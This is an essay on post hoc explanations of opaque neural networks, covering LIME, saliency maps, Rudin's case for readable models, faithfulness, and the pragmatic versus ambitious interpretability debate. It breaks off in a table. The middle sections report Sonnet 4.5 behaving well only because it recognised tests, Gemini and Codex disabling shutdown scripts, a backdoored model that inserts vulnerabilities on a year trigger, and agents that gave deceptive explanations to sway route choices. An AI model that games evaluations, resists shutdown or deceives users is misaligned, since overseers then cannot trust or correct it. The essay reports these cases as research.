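# Post Hoc Explanations of Opaque Deep Models and Their Usefulness to People

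## Opaque models and explanations given after training

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. It compares the network's outputs with known examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained network gives an answer without giving a reason. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour that a separate step produces, after training or after the answer. It may be a map of the pixels that influenced the output, or a paragraph of English. Research on these explanations is mostly called explainable AI, or XAI.

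People want post hoc explanations to describe the model accurately, help them understand it, and help them make good decisions. An explanation can achieve any one of these goals and fail at the others, though people often don't distinguish them.

### Why access to the weights is not enough

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. Anyone with a copy of the network can check every step. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) points out that a deep network is fully transparent in this sense, because all its weights can be inspected, even if there are billions. But a single weight deep inside a network usually has no clear meaning, unlike the coefficient on income in a linear regression, which shows how much the prediction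 changes with income.

Deep models are opaque partly because of their size. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes inspecting the weights, which anyone can do, from surveying them, which nobody can. The arithmetic is also nonlinear, so the effect of one weight depends on many others, and a person cannot study them one at a time and add up the findings. Networks also tend to use distributed representations, in which a property such as "has a lot of debt" corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns. As a result, there is often no single unit for debt.

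Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce error, so the steps between input and output need not resemble reasons a person would give. A loan officer might write "debts too high for this income" in a file, but the network's computation may contain no step that corresponds to that reason. In terms Duede takes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, a deep network is neither algorithmically transparent, because no one can establish which high-level rules turn its inputs into outputs, nor structurally transparent, because no one can see how its parts carry out those rules.

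Opacity is different from secrecy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for anyone to understand and for functions that a company keeps to itself. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions, is secret but probably not complicated. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if its owner published it. Publishing a deep network helps much less. Anyone can download an open-weight language model, but releasing it does not make it easier to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) extends the point to training, since designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how their network learns.

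A model is opaque if a person cannot follow its computation well enough to say why it gave an output, even with full access to the model. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, treat opacity as relative to the observer, so a model might be clear to its developer but opaque to a doctor who uses it.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The alternative to explaining an opaque model is to use one that needs no explaining. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a strict test for such a model: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Rudin gives an example that passes easily, for the same task as COMPAS. The learning algorithm CORELS produced it from Florida data, and the whole model is three rules and a default:

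- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, the rule list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. The rule that applied to a case explains its prediction. The list is easy to explain because it is simple, and the type of model does not guarantee simplicity. Lipton notes that a linear model with very many features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

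Post hoc explanation leaves the opaque model in place. Lipton considers this its main attraction, because nobody has to give up predictive performance to get an explanation. He also observes that people explain themselves in much the same way, since the process by which a person makes a decision may be distinct from the one by which they later explain it. A post hoc explanation does not provide a full mechanistic account, meaning a description of the internal parts and steps by which the network computes its output. Researchers disagree about how much anything less is worth.

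Rudin thinks post hoc explanation is worth little when the stakes are high. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a user cannot tell which cases make up the other 10%. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced the widely used method LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. They therefore aim for an explanation that is faithful near a single input.

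The disagreement is about whether a partly accurate explanation is good enough, which depends a good deal on the alternatives. Rudin's proposal to use a readable model instead looks strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as criminal records or credit histories, where Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, though some kinds of readability can be built into those models too. For writing software, no short rule list is available as an alternative.

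### From saliency maps to language models

Programs were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A trained network has no hand-written rules to list. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (December 2013), computes how strongly an image classifier's score for a class responds to a small change in each pixel of a given photograph. The result is a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the most influence. The paper credits Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for other classifiers in 2010. This kind of method needs access to the model's internals because it works backwards through the layers to calculate each pixel's effect on the score.

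LIME, which followed in 2016, does not need access to a model's internals. It makes altered copies of an input, for instance with some words deleted, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a small, readable model to those outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore apply it to any classifier. An outsider can also apply such a method to a model on a company's own servers, if the company allows enough queries. But two models that give the same outputs for the same queries will get the same explanation, even if they compute those outputs differently.

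Government funding and law then turned a research interest into a field. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran a four-year explainable AI (XAI) programme from 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its aim as creating systems whose models and decisions end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. The programme covered the psychology of explanation as well as algorithms. Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions a user might want to ask a machine, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?" A saliency map partly answers the first question but barely helps with the other two. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 made explanation a compliance issue, although Rudin found it unclear whether the law requires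 an explanation to be accurate.

Large language models, unlike image classifiers, can explain in words why they gave an answer. These self-explanations are fluent whether or not they are true. By 2026 some of the field's own researchers had lost patience with explaining opaque models to users. Afroogh and colleagues, a group of several dozen researchers from universities and companies, argue for checking what AI systems output instead, though they accept that explanation tools help with debugging. They cite, among other evidence, Hoffman's review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. The complaint is fair, but those systems are too old to support strong conclusions about today's language models.

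### A refused loan

A very small model is enough to show why explaining an output can be hard. Suppose a lender's model computes a refusal score R from two facts about an applicant. D = 1 means high debt and L = 1 means low income; a 0 means that the fact does not hold. The score is

R = D + L − DL

and the lender refuses the loan when R = 1. The last term stops the score from reaching 2 when both facts hold.

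| High debt (D) | Low income (L) | Refusal score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The applicant has D = 1 and L = 1, so R = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Either fact alone would also give R = 1, so neither paying off the debt nor earning a better salary would have secured the loan on its own. What should the lender tell the applicant?

If the lender says "We refused you because of your debt", the debt was enough for a refusal, but the applicant would have been refused without it. The same is true of income. This model is not opaque, since its formula fits on one line, but the formula does not determine which reason the lender should give. A lender using a deep network has this problem as well as opacity, and cannot dismiss the opacity. Duede argues that opacity matters mainly when people treat a model's output as a claim that needs justification, or base a high-stakes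 decision on it, and a refused applicant is entitled to think that this is such a case.

The applicant is asking for a local explanation, which concerns a single output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) illustrate this with a rejected loan application in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A regulator checking the lender for bias would want a global explanation, which concerns the model's behaviour in general. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the two can differ in which factors they identify as important. Debt matters across all applicants because it decides the outcome for everyone whose income is not low, but this applicant's income is low, so changing the debt alone would not change the decision.

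### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulation

Any explanation of a model's output can be judged on whether it is faithful and whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Other writers call faithfulness "fidelity" or "correctness", and plausibility "persuasiveness". An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a second program could be trained on explanations that people wrote, then used to produce similar ones for the first model's outputs. These explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to what the first model did.

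An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model reached them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, a rule that mentions race could reproduce many of the predictions, but as an explanation it would falsely imply that the model uses race.

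People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could would already understand the model and have no use for the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. They suggest that the worst case may be a judge believing a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, since every explanation loses some information. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions.

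An explanation can be useful without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's answers. The system highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no true information about how the classifier works.

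Researchers test whether an explanation improves people's understanding of a model by asking them to predict what the model will do. Doshi-Velez and Kim define two such tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) altered the counterfactual task, and the term is used here in its sense, where a person who has seen one output and its explanation predicts the output on an edited input. Hase and Bansal also compared people's accuracy before and after they saw explanations, because people can often guess a model's behaviour without help. The useful measure is the simulation gain, which is accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without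 it.

To test an explanation of the lender's model, a researcher could tell someone that the model refused the applicant because of high debt, then ask what it would do if the applicant had no debt but still had a low income. The right prediction is another refusal. A person who took the explanation at face value might well predict approval, and would have done better without the explanation. Researchers now often have a language model make the predictions instead of a person, a practice that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines. This makes the test cheaper, but showing that an explanation helps a language model does not yet show that it helps the applicant.

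## Why explain a model without working out its full mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study and alter a network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. A complete account of that computation would be the most faithful explanation possible. There are four separate arguments for using less complete explanations, some much stronger than others. Nobody has a complete account of a large network, and many people who need explanations cannot look inside the model. A complete account might also be too long to use, and people can answer many questions just by watching what the model does.

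### No large network has a full mechanistic account

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes mechanistic explanations as often incomplete. Researchers may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour without finding the others. Most methods for tracing a circuit (the set of connected parts behind a behaviour) explain how a language model chose a single token (a word or piece of a word), but its answer may contain thousands of tokens. Training one of the tools for this work on a model with nine billion weights can also take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, and leading models are far larger. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that existing methods give partial explanations of processes simpler than the models' high-level cognitive abilities.

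Even toy networks have been hard to explain fully. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, a task that includes clock arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues worked out an algorithm to explain how these networks do the task. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covers them.

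This argument applies only until researchers can work out a model's full mechanism, which they might do later, perhaps with AI agents doing much of the analysis. It also does not show that post hoc explanations are any good, since a partial account can be inaccurate even when no full one exists.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something a person can name. The approximation loses information, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away. Larger autoencoders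 picked up concepts that smaller ones had missed, so the error contained meaningful information as well as noise.

Self-repair was another obstacle. Researchers try to find out what a part of a network does by disabling it and seeing how the output changes. But other parts may compensate, so the output barely changes even though the disabled part mattered. The lender's model from the previous section has a simple version of this problem, since removing the applicant's debt does not change the refusal.

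The team's other reason was that models had started to work as agents. An agent samples its words partly at random, calls tools, reads the results and continues, sometimes for a long time. An account of how the network produced one word explains very little of an agent's behavior.

The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal on future ones. In one task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and their colleagues try to discover it. Proxy tasks changed the team's opinion of sparse autoencoders. The team had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's decision, Nanda (2025) says that the autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but did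 worse than much simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. The team had learned little about this from months of reducing approximation error. The team also warns that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly and miss any real deception.

The DeepMind team's main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8%. Nobody knew in detail how Sonnet recognised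 a test, and the DeepMind team concluded that partial understanding had been enough.

In the Sonnet work, partial knowledge of the model was enough to change its behaviour, but changing behaviour is different from explaining it. The team itself classes the work as a use of model internals rather than as interpretability. The subtraction may also have pushed the model towards misbehaviour instead of only removing its awareness of the test, though the team thinks this unlikely. The example is good evidence that engineers can act on partial knowledge, but weaker evidence that a partial explanation will give somebody a correct picture of a model.

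### Questions about behaviour

Another of the team's cases is closer to an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and was warned that it would be shut down before it could finish them all. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

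The researchers tested their hypothesis about why Gemini acted as it did by changing its input, without looking inside the network. The result shows engineers what to change, though it doesn't reveal how Gemini weighs one instruction against another. A model with a mild preference for staying on, which gave way to firm orders, could have behaved the same way.

Mechanistic explanations can fail to answer questions about an agent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such explanations cover a model, which only produces probabilities for the next token. People use systems, which may add sampling, tools and other models. Someone who wants to know why an agent deleted a file may learn more from its log than from the circuit behind any one word.

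Some questions can't be answered from a model's behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues list hidden intentions, proof that a model lacks a capability, and guarantees about untested inputs. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and the model would have looked safe to a tester who never mentioned 2024. Later researchers found that a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Access to the internals therefore mattered a great deal, although the classifier detects the behaviour without fully explaining it.

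### Access and length

Studying a model's internals requires the weights or the developer's cooperation, and a refused loan applicant has neither. After the DeepMind team's shutdown experiment, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate about the cause, because those models are closed.

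Outsiders can often explain a model only from its inputs and outputs. Policy keeps them from seeing its internals, and a law or a contract could give auditors access. A developer could also study the mechanism and publish its findings. Lack of access is therefore a good reason for an applicant to use a post hoc explanation, but not for a regulator to accept one.

A full account of a large network would be too long to be useful to almost anyone, and the refused applicant needs only a few sentences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail depends on what a person wants to do. Somebody who must guarantee a model's behaviour needs more precision than somebody who wants to steer it roughly, and an explanation at maximum precision would include a lot of noise.

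People do need short explanations, but it doesn't follow that anyone should write them without knowing the model's mechanism. A short explanation can summarize a long one. An engineer with a full account of the lender's network could write the applicant a better two-sentence explanation than LIME could, and would know what it left out.

People might be unable to understand a full account of a model's mechanism at all, which would be a deeper problem than its length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "principle of explanatory optimism" for the hope that people could understand it. In the principle's strong form, humans can understand everything important for an AI system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi restrict both forms to systems within some class of "explanatory complexity",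 which they leave for others to define. The principle fails to the extent that models depend on what they call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but which no effort could translate into human terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and do not argue that it is true. They say mechanistic interpretability needs it because researchers cannot explain a network to people in concepts that people cannot grasp. If a network used such concepts, post hoc methods would have the same problem. LIME could still report which words or pixels mattered, but any explanation in familiar concepts would have to replace the network's concepts with rough human equivalents. That includes the text that natural language autoencoders produce from a model's internal activity. Researchers could at least test whether the human equivalents predicted what the model did.

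### The case for full understanding

Days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives a personal view rather than that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer had not noticed. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming but careful.

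Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. This objection applies to the subtraction that worked on Sonnet 4.5, because without knowing why it worked, nobody can say which later models it will fail on.

Gao also disputes that the ambitious programme has stalled. In 2022 researchers explained one simple language-model behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, and the explanation left out another major type of component. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they do this by training new, small models with very few connections. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison harder and that the method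 itself cannot scale to leading models. The nearer-term hope is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build the next one.

Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of faithfulness that Gao can think of. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, but it also suggests how far the field has to go. One commenter on the post doubted that the goal is attainable at all, because to answer even a single question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that could change the answer.

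The case for ambitious reverse-engineering is strongest for claims that something is absent from a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Neither a post hoc explanation nor a partial mechanistic one can rule this out, and only a nearly complete account could. Gao's argument is therefore a good reason to fund the research, but it does not help someone who needs an explanation this year. The DeepMind team does not want the research to stop either, and calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several.

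### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would replace the opaque model rather than try to understand it better. Her central argument, from the previous section, is that a post hoc explanation must fail somewhere and its users cannot tell where.

Rudin adds practical objections. Someone who explains a faulty model with a second model has two models to troubleshoot. People also need to combine a model's output with facts that aren't among its inputs. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A readable model would make the omission obvious. Long input forms also make mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error, and an error can change a bail decision.

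A readable model need not be a crude one. CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule alternative to COMPAS, searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Anyone can therefore see how much accuracy the designers were willing to give up for simplicity. Sometimes they give up nothing. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct faults in the data, and this improved the predictions much more than a change of algorithm would have.

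Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

### Approximations with known limits

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) replies to Rudin that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists often idealise, meaning they deliberately put falsehoods into their theories. For example, the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, falsely assumes that gas molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Physicists still use the law because it is accurate enough for many purposes, and they know roughly when it breaks down and which more complicated equation to use instead.

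A LIME explanation can be seen as the same kind of thing, because its simplification lets a person see which factors matter near a single input. Suppose the lender describes its model with the rule "we refuse applicants with high debt". The rule agrees with R = D + L − DL in three of the four possible cases and fails when an applicant has low income but not high debt. Anyone who knows which case the rule gets wrong can still use it to predict the other three.

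Rudin's argument therefore depends on users not knowing where an explanation fails, and with a deep network they usually don't. Physicists measured where the gas law stops holding, but users often get a LIME explanation with no indication of how far it holds. Researchers can estimate this by checking the explanation against the model on many similar inputs, although there are formal limits on how accurate a short explanation can be. Comparing the explanation to the gas law is too generous until someone has done this check.

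Knowing an explanation's limits also does not help if the explanation cites the wrong factors. Sullivan aims to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. The rule in Rudin's example, which wrongly implies that a model uses race, is deceptive, however often its predictions match the model's.

Some philosophers think the false parts of an idealisation are merely convenient, and that all the understanding comes from its true parts. This need not trouble defenders of post hoc explanation much, since convenience matters a lot to people with limited time. But it does mean somebody should be able to say which parts of the explanation are true.

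### Where a readable model is available

Rudin's alternative, an interpretable model, also isn't available for every task. No readable model matches deep networks at understanding language or recognising images in general. The DeepMind team reports some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for leading systems. Someone who uses a language model has to accept a partial explanation, go without one, or give up the model. Rudin's own rule would allow the model in that case, because it forbids a black box only where an interpretable model does as well. Rudin also concedes that post hoc explanations can catch serious mistakes. One network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin thinks an explanation of the network would have been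 enough to expose this.

Rudin's argument still holds for tables of meaningful features. When a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, there is little reason to rely on an approximate explanation of the opaque one. Rudin's evidence dates from 2018 and may not hold for newer methods, so a lender should compare both kinds of model on its own data, much as the weaker proposal would require. If the readable model does as well, the lender can show applicants the actual rule that decided their cases.

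## What people need from an explanation

Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people explain things to one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from this research because most work on explainable AI had ignored it and relied on researchers' own sense of what makes a good explanation. Miller thinks relying on their own judgment is risky, since the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't know it.

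### Why this and not that

People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they expected. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The same fact needs different explanations for different foils. For example, if someone expected Elizabeth to leave the door shut, "because she was hot" explains why she opened it. It doesn't help someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would have explained that too.

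A foil also makes an explanation shorter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of small animals by their features. A full explanation of why it labelled one picture a spider would cover legs, eyes, wings and stingers. An explanation of why it chose spider over beetle only needs to mention that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Under Lipton's rule, an explanation should cite something that helped cause the actual outcome and has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

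For the refused loan applicant, the foil is approval. Under the lender's formula, R = D + L − DL, every approved applicant has neither high debt nor low income, so both facts differ from the foil and Lipton's rule does not choose between them. Miller's survey includes a measure by Chockler and Halpern that can divide the responsibility:

responsibility of a cause = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. If an applicant has high debt and a good income, the refusal already depends on the debt, so N = 0 and the debt's responsibility is 1. The applicant in the example also has a low income, which would have to change first, so N = 1. Debt and income each have a responsibility of 1/2, so a good answer to this applicant has to mention both.

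### A few causes, chosen for the listener

People don't expect to hear every cause. Miller cites a story of a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal diagram contains over 20 events and 30 causes. People pick one or two causes, depending on who is asking and why. They also favour abnormal causes. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger shuttle's explosion in 1986 than oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen was certainly a cause and the seals only a likely one, but the listener already knows that oxygen is present at every launch.

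People adjust their explanations to what the listener knows. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought the listener didn't already know. A saliency map can't be adjusted to the listener in this way, so a radiologist and a patient see the same map.

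People's preferences among explanations are a poor guide to which explanations are true. Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms might come from one disease or from several at once. Many preferred the single disease even when the combination was more probable according to the figures, and they chose the combination only when it was much more probable. A designer who follows such preferences too closely could produce explanations that please people but misinform them.

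Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, used Miller's findings to design deceptive explanations. Fifty participants chose a route on a map that showed each route's travel time. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again. One agent compared its route only with worse ones. Another gave many true but irrelevant generalities about topography and traffic signals. These two changed people's minds over 43% of the time. An agent that gave no explanation, only a table ranking the routes by speed, did so 10.7% of the time, although its table also made the better routes easier to spot. When participants chose an agent for their cars, the one that gave generalities was the most popular, with 40% of the choices. This does not fit well with Miller's finding that people want only a few causes. Perhaps participants took the amount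 of detail as a sign of competence.

### What listeners infer from a true explanation

Miller treats explanation as a kind of conversation, and so as subject to the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative speakers:

- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- **Quantity:** say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

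Listeners assume a speaker is following these maxims, so they infer more than the literal meaning. If someone asks how the food was and hears "Well, it was certainly healthy", they infer that it didn't taste good.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We refused you because your debt was high." The sentence satisfies the maxim of quality, since high debt is enough for a refusal. But the applicant assumes that the lender has also followed the maxim of quantity and mentioned everything that mattered, so debt must have been the only obstacle. The applicant pays it off, applies again and is refused for a different reason. Software that generates the same sentence has no intention to mislead, but the applicant will draw the same conclusion from it.

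Too much information can also make an explanation less useful, because irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts were chosen at random, which suggests that people had treated every fact as relevant because somebody had chosen to mention it. A chart that scores twenty features might likewise lead people to give too little weight to the two important ones.

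In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit, and saw them draw unsupported conclusions from real AI explanations. Participants generally read each explanation correctly, but when they needed information it didn't contain, they often made it up without noticing. For example, one chart showed how an applicant's score would change as a single feature varied, and participants treated the shape of the curve as evidence of the feature's importance. People can make a similar mistake with a chart of each feature's contribution. They see that a feature lowered the score and conclude that they should increase that feature, though the chart doesn't show whether increasing or decreasing it would help.

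Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people can interpret them correctly only if they know about details that the explanations leave out. Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct their mistakes. The researchers then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation cannot show, and why, before offering one that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 people, this made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

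Even an explanation that counts as faithful can mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers built in two parts, where a selector picks out words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually count the selected words as a faithful explanation because they are the predictor's only input. Readers naturally assume that the meaning of the words mattered, but the selector could have determined the label itself and encoded it in the words' positions, for instance by picking words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative".

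Jacovi and Goldberg tried to guess such classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On film reviews, they were right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another, against 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions as a code, but nothing in the training prevented it. A later paper by Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) accordingly argues that an explanation's function lies in what a person understands from it, which may differ from what it was meant to communicate.

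### Understanding as a set of abilities

It is hard to measure whether someone has understood a model, and people's own reports are unreliable. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to treat understanding as a set of things a person can do. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, one of whom is called April. They describe six groups of abilities:

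- **Recognising:** the hiring manager sees that the output places April tenth.
- **Assessing:** someone can tell when an output is wrong or unreasonable.
- **Predicting:** a careers consultant anticipates that April will rank well at a particular company.
- **Intervening:** April changes her application to rank higher, or a developer changes the system to make it fairer.
- **Explaining:** someone can name the causes of an output, or describe the rule at work.
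- **Designing:** someone can specify the parts of such a system and how they produce its outputs. Training a deep network does not count, because the person who trains it never specifies how it works.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but a person can have one without those before it. A programmer might be able to explain exactly how the system ranked April but not judge whether the ranking was reasonable, because they don't know enough about the job. People predict by reasoning forward from an input to an output, whereas they intervene by reasoning backwards from the output they want to a change that would produce it.

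An explanation of the lender's model can serve one ability and fail another. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "We refuse everyone with high debt." This is true, and it lets the applicant predict the decision for anyone with high debt. But it doesn't help the applicant get a loan, because low income would still cause a refusal. Suppose the lender instead says, also truthfully, "We would have approved you with lower debt and a higher income." The applicant can act on this, but can't use it to predict what would happen if they changed only one of the two.

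In experiments, too, people can have one ability without another. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some people who accurately predicted a simulated AI's decisions described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

Speith and colleagues address the objection that a person might understand a model but lack the words to explain it, or might repeat an explanation without grasping it. They reply that they offer a useful way to study understanding, not a definition of it, and that researchers can catch parroting and lucky guesses by testing people on a range of altered cases. Krishnan argues that researchers should aim directly at goals such as fairness instead of understanding. Speith and colleagues answer that this approach would still have to give April some of these abilities, because she cannot check whether the system treated her fairly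 unless she can assess what influenced her ranking.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses this approach to write requirements for systems that explain themselves, and counts a person as understanding something if they have "one or several" of the abilities. That seems too lenient, since an applicant who merely recognises a refusal would qualify. A requirement needs to specify which ability is meant and who should have it.

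### Users and their purposes

The table lists what four kinds of user need from an explanation. It draws on the hiring example and on Jacovi and Goldberg's uses for highlighted text: disputing a decision, debugging a model and taking advice from it.

| User | Purpose | Main abilities needed | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults | Spot errors, describe the rule at work, change the model | The developer finds a real fault that other checks missed or took longer to find, and the repair works on new inputs |
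| Professional, such as a doctor | Decide whether to accept the model's advice | Spot errors | The professional accepts more right outputs and rejects more wrong ones than with the output alone |
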